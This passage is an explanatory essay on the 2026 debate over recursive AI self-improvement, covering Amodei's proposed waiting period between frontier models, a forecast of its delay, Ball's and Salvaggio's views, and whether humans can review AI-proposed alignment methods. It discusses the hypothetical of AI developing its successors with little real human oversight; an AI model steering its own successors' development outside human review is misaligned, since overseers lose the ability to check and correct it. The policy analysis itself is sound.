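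Anthropic's chief executive is more concerned about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that as AI does more of the work of building its successors, development could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training, and wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies to confirm that they have done so.

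In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has so far committed to 14.

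Such a wait may slow progress less than its length suggests. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. The figures depend on one uncertain forecast, but they are far below the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from slowing down. Some politicians want to go further, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports on a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

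Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, sees a narrower danger. He wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November that letting AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight would be a bad idea, and that he supports laws against it. But he found almost no evidence that this was happening. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers very often specify them. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because companies need capable AI to monitor agents, secure their computers and do alignment research.

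Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that runaway self-improvement is possible. He argues that recent gains come largely from tasks with automatically checkable answers, and that they may not carry over to the other abilities a system would need to improve itself. He compares a closed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, which produces noise. He says that each loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal, and that the results can be only as good as that signal.

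The microphone comparison fits a model that trains only on its own text better than it fits a research agent that runs real experiments, but Salvaggio's point about signals applies to both. His view implies that people have to keep supplying good standards for progress to continue, whereas Amodei's implies that progress will continue anyway, so people have to keep checking the standards.

Ball adds that people should be in control "not just in name but in actual fact", which may be harder than writing a veto into the rules. At half an hour each, one person would need about 20 working weeks to read the 1,601 methods that the automated alignment researchers proposed. Ten people could just finish within a 14-day waiting period. If the AI proposed ten times as many methods, those ten people would have to leave most of the reading to other AI systems, and their approval would depend on whether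 those systems had flagged what mattered.
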